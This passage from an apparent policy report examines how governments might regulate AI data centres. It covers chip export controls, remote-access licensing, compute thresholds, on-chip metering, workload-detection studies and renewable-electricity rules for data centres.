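Export controls regulate chips rather than the data centres that house them. Sastry and colleagues explain that governments find chips attractive to regulate because they are physical objects that a seller can withhold and an official can count, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A few companies also dominate key steps in making chips.

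The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls to limit China's ability to obtain technology for its military. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000.

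In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the licensing policy for some chips bound for China and Macau. The bureau used to presume it would refuse a licence, and now reviews each application case by case. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reports that the change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 is below the TPP limit. Sellers must also meet conditions on who will use the chips and for what.

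Regulators can apply a chip threshold without knowing what workload the chip will run, and customs officers can in principle check a model number against a list. But the threshold applies only when a chip is sold, and Chinese companies found that they could rent computing power instead. The October 2023 rule barred exports of the chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out their computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose in the ranking of top importers of advanced US chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

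The bureau's response took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere abroad that gives certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation relayed by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many H100s draw less than 1 MW before cooling.

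The bureau counts only the computing power that the restricted customers can use. A data centre with 50,000 H100s is below the threshold if it has no such customers, but would exceed it by renting 800 of them to a Chinese company. The bureau adds up this computing power across "linked data centers" that share work, so the operator has to know its customers at every connected site.

The same rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced GPUs to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, in addition to the about 40 countries already covered, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Shipments to US-headquartered companies in the five added countries are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports that include the chips' TPP and quantity. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports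 and power use.

The new rule formally ended the broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the bureau never enforced. The earlier rule would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100s, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s would have needed only a notification. The threshold for rented computing is now less than half that number, though it applies only to customers from restricted countries.

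### Who is liable inside a data centre

The November rule extends liability to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That includes operators who had no part in importing the chips. The bureau made no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies.

Liability can also begin after the chips are delivered. If an operator starts to give a restricted customer that much computing from chips already installed, the bureau treats this as a new transfer, and the owner or operator must obtain authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

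Colocation landlords often do not know which chips their tenants have installed. Even before the new rule, National Law Review's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warned them that US controls apply to a GPU for its whole life. A non-US landlord could be liable for restricted chips that a tenant or sub-tenant brought in. It advised landlords to find out which GPUs are in the building, who owns them, who has access to them and what they are used for.

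The bureau has given operators a commercial reason to collect this information. In WilmerHale's reading, an exporter is presumed to know of a violation if a foreign data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, so a cautious seller would refuse to ship. The bureau has few inspectors abroad compared with the number of data centres, but it can make sellers ask the questions. A county could not do the same, because it controls only land and permits among the things an operator needs.

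The chip model alone can put an operator at legal risk, whoever the customer is. In May 2025 the bureau issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, Chinese AI chips that it presumes were made or supplied without the required authorisation. Anyone who uses or services them, in any country, may be breaking US law, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

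One exemption in the November rule depends on the workload as well as the hardware. No licence is needed if the data centre provides the computing only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks or suggests products or content, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The tool must do nothing else and may not generate new content. The bureau cannot verify this from the hardware, so it has to rely on what the parties report, as Norway does with its register.

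The bureau's authority to regulate rented computing at all is also uncertain. The bureau had advised companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale therefore doubts that the bureau has clear statutory authority for every part of the rule. The bureau nevertheless holds that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, which suggests that some operators could be liable for contracts they had thought lawful.

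### The cluster threshold of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 based a reporting requirement on the cluster, a unit between the single chip and the whole building. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the duty as applying to cloud providers that host clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second of capacity and networking above 100 gigabits per second. A separate threshold covered developers' training runs.

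An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, which means it can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. The threshold was therefore equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At about 700 watts each, the chips alone would have drawn 70 MW. The cluster Meta used to train Llama 3 would have been far below the threshold. The networking condition excluded large collections of machines that could not train a model together, such as servers doing unrelated work for thousands of customers.

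A cluster threshold has two advantages over the moratorium bill's equipment test. It measures computing capacity directly, so efficient cooling or a different arrangement of racks does not change the result. It also excludes a bank's data centre with few accelerators, whatever its size. The threshold would still have covered a scientific supercomputer of that speed, but its owner would only have had to file a report.

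The threshold would have covered smaller sites over time, because each new generation of accelerators reaches 10²⁰ with fewer chips and less power. A megawatt threshold has the opposite effect, permitting more AI output as chips improve. A government that wants to track only the largest clusters must therefore keep raising a computing threshold and lowering a megawatt threshold.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about 15 months after Biden signed it. Ansari argues that the order proved such reporting to be administratively workable, which is a generous conclusion given how briefly it was in force. He concedes that nobody tested whether companies would report accurately and completely when they had reason to hide something.

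### Meters and licences inside the chip

Some researchers want to build the rule into the accelerator itself. A chip could count its own operations, prove where it is, or stop working without a valid licence. Ansari sorts 20 such proposals and existing practices by their purpose (monitoring, verification or enforcement) and by how ready they are. Several appear at more than one readiness level, because a simple version may exist while a secure one does not.

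| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Works now | Cloud billing and usage records; telemetry that classifies jobs, with a cooperative provider; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusal of cloud access; export controls; licences that require only reports |
| Near term: engineering, but no basic research | Customer identity checks; software that estimates a chip's location; a chip registry; attestation with existing commercial features; limits on cluster networking from outside the chip; broader controls on chipmaking supplies |
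| Needs research | Metering on the chip; secure attestation of jobs; proof of training; a separate processor that supervises the chip; built-in off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several parties approve it; networking limits inside the chip |

Attestation here means cryptographic evidence about a chip or the software running on it. Almost everything in the top row works without any change to the chip, so a national regulator could start now with billing records and inspections. Its hardware rules would then mostly involve counting machines.

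Of the proposals that involve the chip itself, location checks are the closest to being used. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Such a system could reveal that someone had moved a chip from Malaysia to China, but it would not detect or prevent a Chinese company renting a chip that stayed in Malaysia.

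Metering is harder, and Ansari describes three designs for it. The first scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates and that only a new licence can top up. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The second puts a "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors all instructions and data passing in and out. The third reuses counters that H100s already have for operations, memory traffic and power. It is the cheapest but offers the least assurance, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging. Ansari suggests the counters for domestic rules with cooperative providers and the enclosed processor for international agreements.

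Offline licensing would add a penalty to metering by cutting a GPU to 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to switch on, but securing a licence against an owner who has physical access to the chip remains an unsolved problem. Ansari argues that the protection need not be perfect, as long as evading it costs a company more than complying and tampering by a state leaves evidence for inspectors, much as with nuclear safeguards.

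One estimate in Ansari's review is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to be in use. If work started at the beginning of 2027, this would happen between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Deployment is slow because a new design does not change the accelerators already in data centres, which stay in use until their owners replace them. The estimate assumes that the firms cooperate. Another assessment in the review rates the mechanisms as low in readiness and notes the lack of working prototypes.

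Ansari adds a reason from outside engineering that governments have limited time to require special features in chips. They can require them now because TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all the most advanced processors, but China is spending heavily to end its dependence on those companies. His sources disagree on how close China is to succeeding, so nobody can say when that time will run out.

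The political objections may be as serious as the technical ones. Few countries would willingly import chips that a foreign government could switch off in their hospitals and banks, and Ansari rates remote disablement as speculative for that reason. One proposal would require all or most of a group of governments to agree before chips were disabled, but nobody has worked out the details. A wrong decision would also harm users with no connection to AI, since a university whose licence lapsed would lose 99% of its computing power.

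A simple meter would still not solve the problem of shared machines, because it counts the operations in a weather forecast the same way as those in a training run. A regulator could learn from it only that a chip has been busy. The guarantee processor is meant to do more. Its designers propose that it could verify which data a developer used for training, and even show that certain operations did not take place. To do that, it would have to record details of the job itself, some of which a customer might consider trade secrets.

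## Rules written on workload

To enforce a rule on workload, officials have to find out what kind of job a computing job is (such as training, inference or a weather simulation), how much computing it uses, or exactly what it computes, for example which data a developer used to train a model. Each question needs different evidence, and officials who can answer one may have no way to answer the others.

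*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines which of these questions a cloud provider could answer without reading its customers' code. It was written while President Biden's AI order was in force, and it argues that providers should help enforce such rules by keeping records, checking who their customers are and, if necessary, cutting them off. The order has since been revoked, but the paper's technical analysis does not depend on it.

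*Governing Through the Cloud* concluded that cloud providers could probably recognise large training and inference jobs (workload classification) and estimate how much computing a job had used (compute accounting). But a provider could not verify the exact content of a job without seeing the customer's code or data.

### What a cloud provider already knows

| Record | Did providers hold it in 2024? | Question it helps to answer |
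|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and login addresses | Yes | Who the customer is |
| Machines rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Kind of job; amount of computing |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Kind of job; amount of computing |
| How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some did | Kind of job; amount of computing |
| Customer's code, data and settings | No | Exactly what the job computes |

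In 2024, a provider could infer from the rental record alone that a customer who asked for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network was probably planning a large training run. Maintenance data can narrow this down, because accelerators in large training runs work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little traffic with the internet. Six providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collected such data already, to run their services better.

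Earlier researchers tried automatic classification on more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their software was 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs that used ten different model designs. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. They added that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

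A provider can calculate an upper limit on a customer's compute use by multiplying the number of chips rented by the hours rented and the chips' top speed. One million chip-hours on H100s, for example, allows at most about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations on 16-bit numbers, however the customer divides the time between jobs. The provider can get closer to the true figure by reading the chips' counters or measuring memory traffic. Power use is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

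This arrangement works best when the provider and the customer are separate companies. Many leading AI developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the companies that do, and Heim and colleagues warn that this gives both sides unusually strong reasons to report falsely. They suggest outside scrutiny, spot checks and protection for whistleblowers. At such sites, officials would want evidence that does not come from the operator.

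### Thresholds on training computation

The EU and the United States have both based legal duties on the amount of computing used to train an AI model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). President Biden's executive order required developers to report to the federal government above a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations. It also called for US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models of that size.

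Neither threshold explains how to count the operations. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) gives two methods, which developers can replace with others. The hardware method is:

C = N × L × H × U

The number of operations is C = N × H × U × L, where N is the number of chips, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, U is the average share of that speed achieved, and L is the time in seconds. Meta's 16,000 H100s, each running at half its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would pass 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks and 10²⁶ in just under five months.

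The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models, C is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations. Usually only the developer knows the parameter and token counts, whereas a data-centre operator can supply most of what the hardware method needs. Each method can therefore be used to check the other.

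Developers' estimates may be off by 30% either way. A developer who reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ may have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. An official could not settle a case that close even with perfect records, but could settle one where the model is several times above or below the threshold.

The Commission generally counts all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten, the computing behind all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. Safety tests do not count, nor do failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. The Commission also leaves out the training of a "parent" model whose knowledge the developer passes on to the new one. These distinctions depend on each job's purpose. A cloud provider would see the same chips running at much the same rate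 during a failed experiment and a successful one, so its total for a customer could be well above the legal figure.

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. US export controls rate a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who switched to 8-bit numbers could reach 10²⁵ operations in about half the time on the same chips, although their export rating would stay the same.

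A lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission first proposed 10²² and raised it after a consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The law firm quotes the Commission describing training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A model for a defined task, such as weather forecasting, is likely to fall outside the rules, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also use other technical criteria to classify a model as carrying systemic risk.

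The EU's duties apply to the company that provides the model, not to the building where it was trained. A hall with 1,000 H100s, whose chips draw only 0.7 MW, could train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations in about eight months. A campus of several hundred megawatts could run finished models all year without passing any threshold, because answering users' questions is not training. A training threshold would be little help to a government that wanted to limit or locate AI data centres, though the government could use it to decide which developers to question about their computing.

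The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand information, test models, order a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Faster permits for AI

A definition of workload can also determine which projects get favourable treatment. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. The White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation".

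Agencies were to offer qualifying projects loans, grants and tax incentives, find ways to spare them full environmental reviews, and open federal land to them. Any data centre that meets the definition qualifies automatically, since adding more than 100 MW of load is one way to qualify. A cloud company planning 150 MW of ordinary web hosting would not meet the definition, so what counts as AI directly affects which sites get built faster.

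Trump listed inference beside training, so officials only have to separate AI from other work, which is easier than separating training from inference. But the wording is ambiguous in other ways. If "AI" modifies only "inference", a weather centre could argue that its simulations qualify. If a 180 MW building has 110 MW of accelerators and 70 MW of ordinary servers, the accelerators alone would seem to be enough to qualify. "Dedicated" could refer to the owner's plan on the day of the application or to the building's actual use five years later.

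A project can also qualify if the Secretary of Commerce determines that its sponsor has committed $500 million. Nobody has to determine whether the load is dedicated to AI, or withdraw the benefits if the owner later rents the machines out for other work. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), mentions the 100 MW threshold but not the AI condition.

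Sanders's moratorium bill, which limits data centres, would give the owner of a 120 MW hall a reason to describe its work as ordinary computing, whereas Trump's order, which offers benefits, gives the same owner a reason to call it AI. Officials can check such claims more easily when granting a benefit, because they can refuse a loan until the applicant produces records. To enforce a limit, they have to find the evidence themselves. Most of the order's benefits, however, come before construction, when there are no computing jobs to examine.

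### Three detection studies from 2026

Once a site is running, officials might use instruments to check what its owner has told them. Three studies from 2026 tested how well instruments can detect training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Software can collect these readings every second without slowing the job or revealing the customer's data or code. The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, film rendering and scientific calculation.

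They then trained a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was 98.2% accurate on runs it had not seen, and at least 99% accurate on ordinary jobs on a GPU model missing from its training data. Nvidia releases new models often, and a regulator could not rebuild its detector each time. The study was small compared with a real AI cluster, though. No machine had more than eight GPUs, and the experiments took about 117 GPU-hours in total. The readings also pass through software that the machine's operator controls, so the method suits a cloud provider checking its customers better than a government checking an owner, unless the chips have protected meters built in.

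Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that dependence by using a current probe that belongs to the inspector. They clamped it around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise by its last step, in which the chip updates the model's parameters.

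The accuracy figure does not yet cover other chips or thousands of chips working on one model. Inspectors would also need physical access to the machines and probably a continuous presence on site. A government might accept this for a handful of sites under an international agreement, but probably not for every colocation hall in a country.

A single meter for a whole building would be cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on the swings in power use that training causes, which repeat about once a second as the accelerators alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Inference for many users has no such steady rhythm. The rhythm of a real training run drifts, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes.

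Their detector recognised at least 96% of training runs when set to raise a false alarm 1% of the time, with both rates measured over five-minute periods. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, far more often than billing requires. But all the data came from a simulated data centre in which one large job used nine-tenths of the AI power. The researchers based the training part of the simulation on published measurements. They built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real site.

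Kimpson and colleagues also point out that their method detects a regular rhythm, not training itself. Some non-AI calculations have a similar cycle, and inference may too if an operator runs it in large batches overnight. Officials cannot tell from the meter how large a training run is, which they would need to know if the law allowed small runs.

All three studies found that detection becomes less reliable when an operator deliberately disguises training. They measured different things, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the methods. The telemetry result is the best supported of the three for a cloud provider with ordinary customers. The facility meter would be the most practical for a government, but it has not been tested on a real building.

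### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms when the work it looks for is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a recall of 98.9%, the share of training it caught, and a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the share of other work it wrongly labelled as training. Suppose a rule covers training, and 20 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are covered. At those rates, the classifier would flag about 20 training jobs and 30 others, so most of its alarms would be false.

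- Of the 20 covered jobs, it would flag 20 × 0.989, or about 20.
- Of the 980 other jobs, it would flag 980 × 0.0306, or about 30.

The provider would get about 50 alarms from the 1,000 jobs, and 30 of them would be for customers who had done nothing the rule covers. In the study, more than 97% of the alarms were correct because well over half the runs were training. If only two of the 1,000 jobs were covered, there would be about 31 false alarms and two true ones.

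Providers can reduce false alarms by screening jobs by size first. Suppose billing records show that only 60 of the 1,000 jobs used enough computing to concern the regulator, and that these include all 20 covered jobs. If the classifier ran only on those 60, it would wrongly flag about one of the 40 that are not covered. Compute accounting cannot tell training from other workloads, but it removes most of the jobs that could cause false alarms.

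Repeated checks might also reduce errors. Rahman and Tajdari scored their classifier on 30-second stretches, and a week-long job contains more than 20,000 of them. Random errors will average out over the week, but if a scientific simulation resembles training, the classifier will keep making the same mistake. For the facility meter, a day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. To reduce these, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence across periods, and had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They warn that errors at a real site may be less independent than in their simulation.

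Providers can also limit the harm from false alarms. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers to declare what workloads they run, use the classifier to check the declarations, and investigate any mismatches. A wrongly flagged customer would then only have to answer some questions.

### Training and a building "for AI"

Even a perfect training detector would not be enough to tell whether a building is an AI data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier only detects whether a GPU is training a model, so it puts inference in the same class as mining and film rendering. A hall that answers chatbot questions for millions of people would be classed as "not training", although both Trump's order and Sanders's bill treat such work as AI. Gargiulo and Kulp's three-way classifier would be more useful for identifying AI data centres.

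A detector of AI workloads would correctly flag a bank that trains a small fraud-detection model on a few GPUs, but few people would call the bank's building an AI data centre for that reason.

Most large cloud halls are somewhere in between. One might spend 30% of its accelerator hours on training, 25% on inference and 45% on rendering and simulation. AI would then account for more than half the accelerator hours, but perhaps less than half the floor space if the hall also has many rows of ordinary servers. Classification cannot settle which measure makes the building "for AI", so a legislature would have to choose one, as Norway would for centres that "mainly" mine cryptocurrency.

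The exact content of a job can still matter. Forecasters, for example, now train some weather models much as companies train chatbots. A detector would identify such a job as training, and the provider's records might show more than 10²³ operations, but the model would probably still fall outside the EU's rules on general-purpose AI because it does only one thing. Officials can learn that from the developer or by testing the model, but not from the chips' power use.

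### What customers want to keep private

Cloud providers usually promise not to look at customers' data unless they have permission, need to keep their machines running, or are under a legal order. Hospitals, banks and law firms depend on that promise, and a provider that read their code to check for AI would lose them as customers. Providers can keep the promise under a rule that requires information only on the kind of job and the amount of computing. Heim and colleagues propose protecting customers further by having providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so that most usage records would never reach the government.

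Even less intrusive data can be harmful. Heim and colleagues note that detailed readings from inside a machine could expose something about the customer's data. Gargiulo and Kulp review work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models and even users' text. Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second readings carry much less information than those from a probe that takes ten million a second. A regulator who installed probes would need to strictly limit who could keep the recordings.

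Heim and colleagues suggest using confidential computing to check exactly what a workload contains. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a protected area that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The chip can then attest to a single fact about the job, such as that the developer did not use a certain dataset, while the rest stays secret. In 2024 nobody had fully proved such checks in commercial use, and they would need the customer's cooperation.

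Foreign customers also worry that a government might use the records for other purposes. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires Chinese companies to assist state intelligence work, and a 2022 case in which the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. If only one country imposed reporting duties, it might therefore lose cloud customers to others.

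## Rules on where the electricity comes from

To check where a data centre's electricity comes from, officials need a meter reading, a supply contract and the output records of a power plant. None of these reveals a customer's code or data, so a rule on the source of electricity avoids most of the privacy objections to workload rules, which officials can check only with records or instruments from inside the building.

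Such a rule also treats a bank's data centre, a cryptocurrency mine and an AI campus alike. This does no harm if the aim is to cut emissions or protect the grid, but the rule would do little to slow AI unless it made power much more expensive or much slower to obtain.

### Four designs

Governments have adopted or proposed four designs, which rely on different evidence.

| Design | What the operator must do | What officials can check | What they could miss |
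|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable share | Cover a set percentage of consumption with renewable power | Meter readings against certificates | Whether the purchase changed anything on the grid |
| New supply | Buy from renewable plants that would not otherwise exist | The contract, and the plant's age, location and subsidy history | Whether the developer would have built the plant anyway |
| Generation on or near the site | Provide power plants or storage to match the site's demand | The plant's capacity and output | How clean the plant is, unless the rule covers its fuel |
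| Emissions standard with a fee | Keep emissions per megawatt-hour (MWh) below a limit, or pay for each tonne above it | Meter readings, fuel use and published figures for the grid | Differences between hours, if the figures are yearly averages |

Germany and China set a renewable share for data centres' electricity, and Singapore makes green power a condition of new capacity. Ireland requires both new supply and generation on or near the site. The Clean Cloud Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create an emissions standard with a fee.

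All four designs can work in a colocation hall. In Germany, for example, the required share, currently 50%, applies to the data centre's total consumption, so a landlord can calculate its obligation from the building's meter without knowing which chips its tenants installed.

### Certificates and additionality

Power from every plant on a grid mixes, so nobody can trace a kilowatt-hour from a wind farm to a server. Governments instead use certificates to track renewable power. A renewable plant receives one certificate, called a guarantee of origin in Europe, for each megawatt-hour it generates, and its owner can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. When a buyer claims the renewable power, the registry cancels the certificate so that nobody else can claim the same power.

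Certificates make a renewable share easy to check. A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh a year, so a 50% share requires 438,000 cancelled certificates, at one per MWh. An official only has to compare the certificates cancelled with the electricity used.

The purchase may still not change how electricity is generated. *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, a critical article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, points out that a data centre in Germany can buy certificates from Norwegian hydropower while a gas plant supplies its actual electricity. The article also reports a forecast that German data centres will use about 80 TWh in 2045, roughly four times as much as today, which implies they now use about 20 TWh. Norway's hydro plants generate around 140 TWh a year, mostly from decades-old dams. Their certificates could cover German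 data centres' current use several times over without any new plants, although other buyers want the certificates too.

Additionality means that a purchase leads to new electricity supply that would not otherwise exist. No document can prove it, because it depends on what a developer would have done without the purchase. Regulators therefore use proxies, such as the plant's age or whether it has received a subsidy. The developer of a new plant may still have decided to build it before the purchase.

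### Annual and hourly matching

Under annual matching, a company compares the clean power it bought over a year with the electricity it used that year. Hourly matching counts clean power only against electricity used in the same hour. The difference is largest for a customer like a data centre, which runs day and night.

Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 MW, or 2,400 MWh a day, and buys the output of a solar farm that generates 2,400 MWh in twelve hours of daylight. Counted over the whole day, the purchase covers 100% of consumption. Counted hour by hour, it covers only 1,200 MWh, or 50%, because the farm produces an average of 200 MW while the sun is up and the data centre can use only half of that. A real solar farm would do slightly worse because it produces less than 100 MW around dawn and dusk.

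To close the gap with storage, the operator would need a battery that could deliver 100 MW for twelve hours, and a slightly larger solar farm to make up for the energy lost in charging and discharging. Most batteries on today's grids run for only two to four hours at full power, so a cheaper solution would usually include wind or another source that works at night.

Annual matching can still cut emissions. In the example, the solar farm sends its surplus 1,200 MWh to the grid during the day. If this reduces emissions from gas plants by at least as much as the data centre's night-time demand adds, there is no net increase. In a region that already has more solar power at noon than it can use, the surplus displaces little gas, so the night-time gas adds to total emissions. Whether annual matching is good enough therefore depends on the grid, and the answer changes as a country builds more solar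 farms.

Qingyu Xu and colleagues at Princeton University simulated large customers in the United States buying clean electricity under different matching rules. In their model, annual matching made almost no difference to long-run emissions, because the wind and solar farms those customers paid for mostly replaced ones that developers would have built anyway. Hourly matching cut emissions and gave developers a reason to build storage and clean plants that run in any weather, but it cost the buyers more.

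Iegor Riepin and Tom Brown at the Technical University of Berlin modelled Europe's electricity system and found that a buyer could match 90–95% of its consumption hour by hour for only a small premium over annual matching, mainly by adding batteries to wind and solar power. Beyond about 95%, the cost rose steeply because the last few percent of consumption falls on windless winter evenings. A legislature could get most of the benefit by requiring 90% hourly matching.

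These results depend on what developers would have built without the extra customers. Michael Giovanniello and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this for plants that make hydrogen with grid electricity, which raise the same question because they also use a lot of power. Annual matching led to high emissions if the hydrogen makers' wind and solar farms competed with other projects, but it worked well if the farms were built in addition to everything else developers would build. The case for the more expensive hourly rule is therefore weaker in a country that can ensure the new power plants are additional. All three teams simulated purchases, and none measured the effect of an actual data-centre rule.

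### Renewable shares in Germany and China

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 has required data centres to run on 50% renewable electricity since January 2024, rising to 100% on 1 January 2027, according to *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert and Herbrich, 2024). Operators have to meet the requirement only on their balance sheet (*bilanziell*), so certificates from an old dam in another country are enough.

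The government's bill, published by the Bundestag (2026), would delay the 100% duty by three years, to 1 January 2030, and keep the balance-sheet method. A ministry draft in April 2026 had still kept the 2027 date, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Members debated the bill on 24 September and sent it to the economic affairs committee, according to the Bundestag's *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten* (2026). Netzpolitik.org expected parliament to pass it in November. The 2027 date applies until the bill becomes law.

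Julian Bothe of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the effects of automated systems, objects to the balance-sheet method. Bothe (2026), in *Stellungnahme anlässlich der geplanten Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes*, calls for a duty to use additional renewable power fed into the German grid. In a written statement for the committee's hearing on 5 October, he warned that the planned changes to the law, combined with the balance-sheet rule, would raise energy use and emissions and prolong Germany's dependence on fossil fuels, according to the Bundestag's *Unterschiedliche Bewertungen der Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). The three-year delay itself does little damage where operators would have met the 100% duty with certificates from existing plants, because it only postpones those purchases.

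Bitkom, the digital industry's association, takes the opposite view. Its *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) argues that the existing renewable rule already goes far beyond what German law requires of other sectors, and that any further rules should be European and cover all sectors. The complaint is reasonable on climate grounds, since a tonne of carbon dioxide from a steelworks' electricity does the same harm as a tonne from a data centre's. It is a weaker answer to concerns about growth, because the government expects data-centre capacity to double by 2030 and few other industries are adding demand that fast.

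Enforcement is weak in any case. The bill's clause on fines covers operators that miss the efficiency limits or the targets for reusing waste heat, but not those that miss the renewable share. Spot checks would cover the data that operators report, so an operator could be punished more easily for reporting a false renewable share than for having a low one. Only 319 of an estimated 1,000 data centres that had to report were named in the ministry's first register, published in August 2026, and another 166 appeared anonymously. The bill would also let operators withhold trade secrets from publication, and Bothe wants the law to state that they must normally still publish figures for each site.

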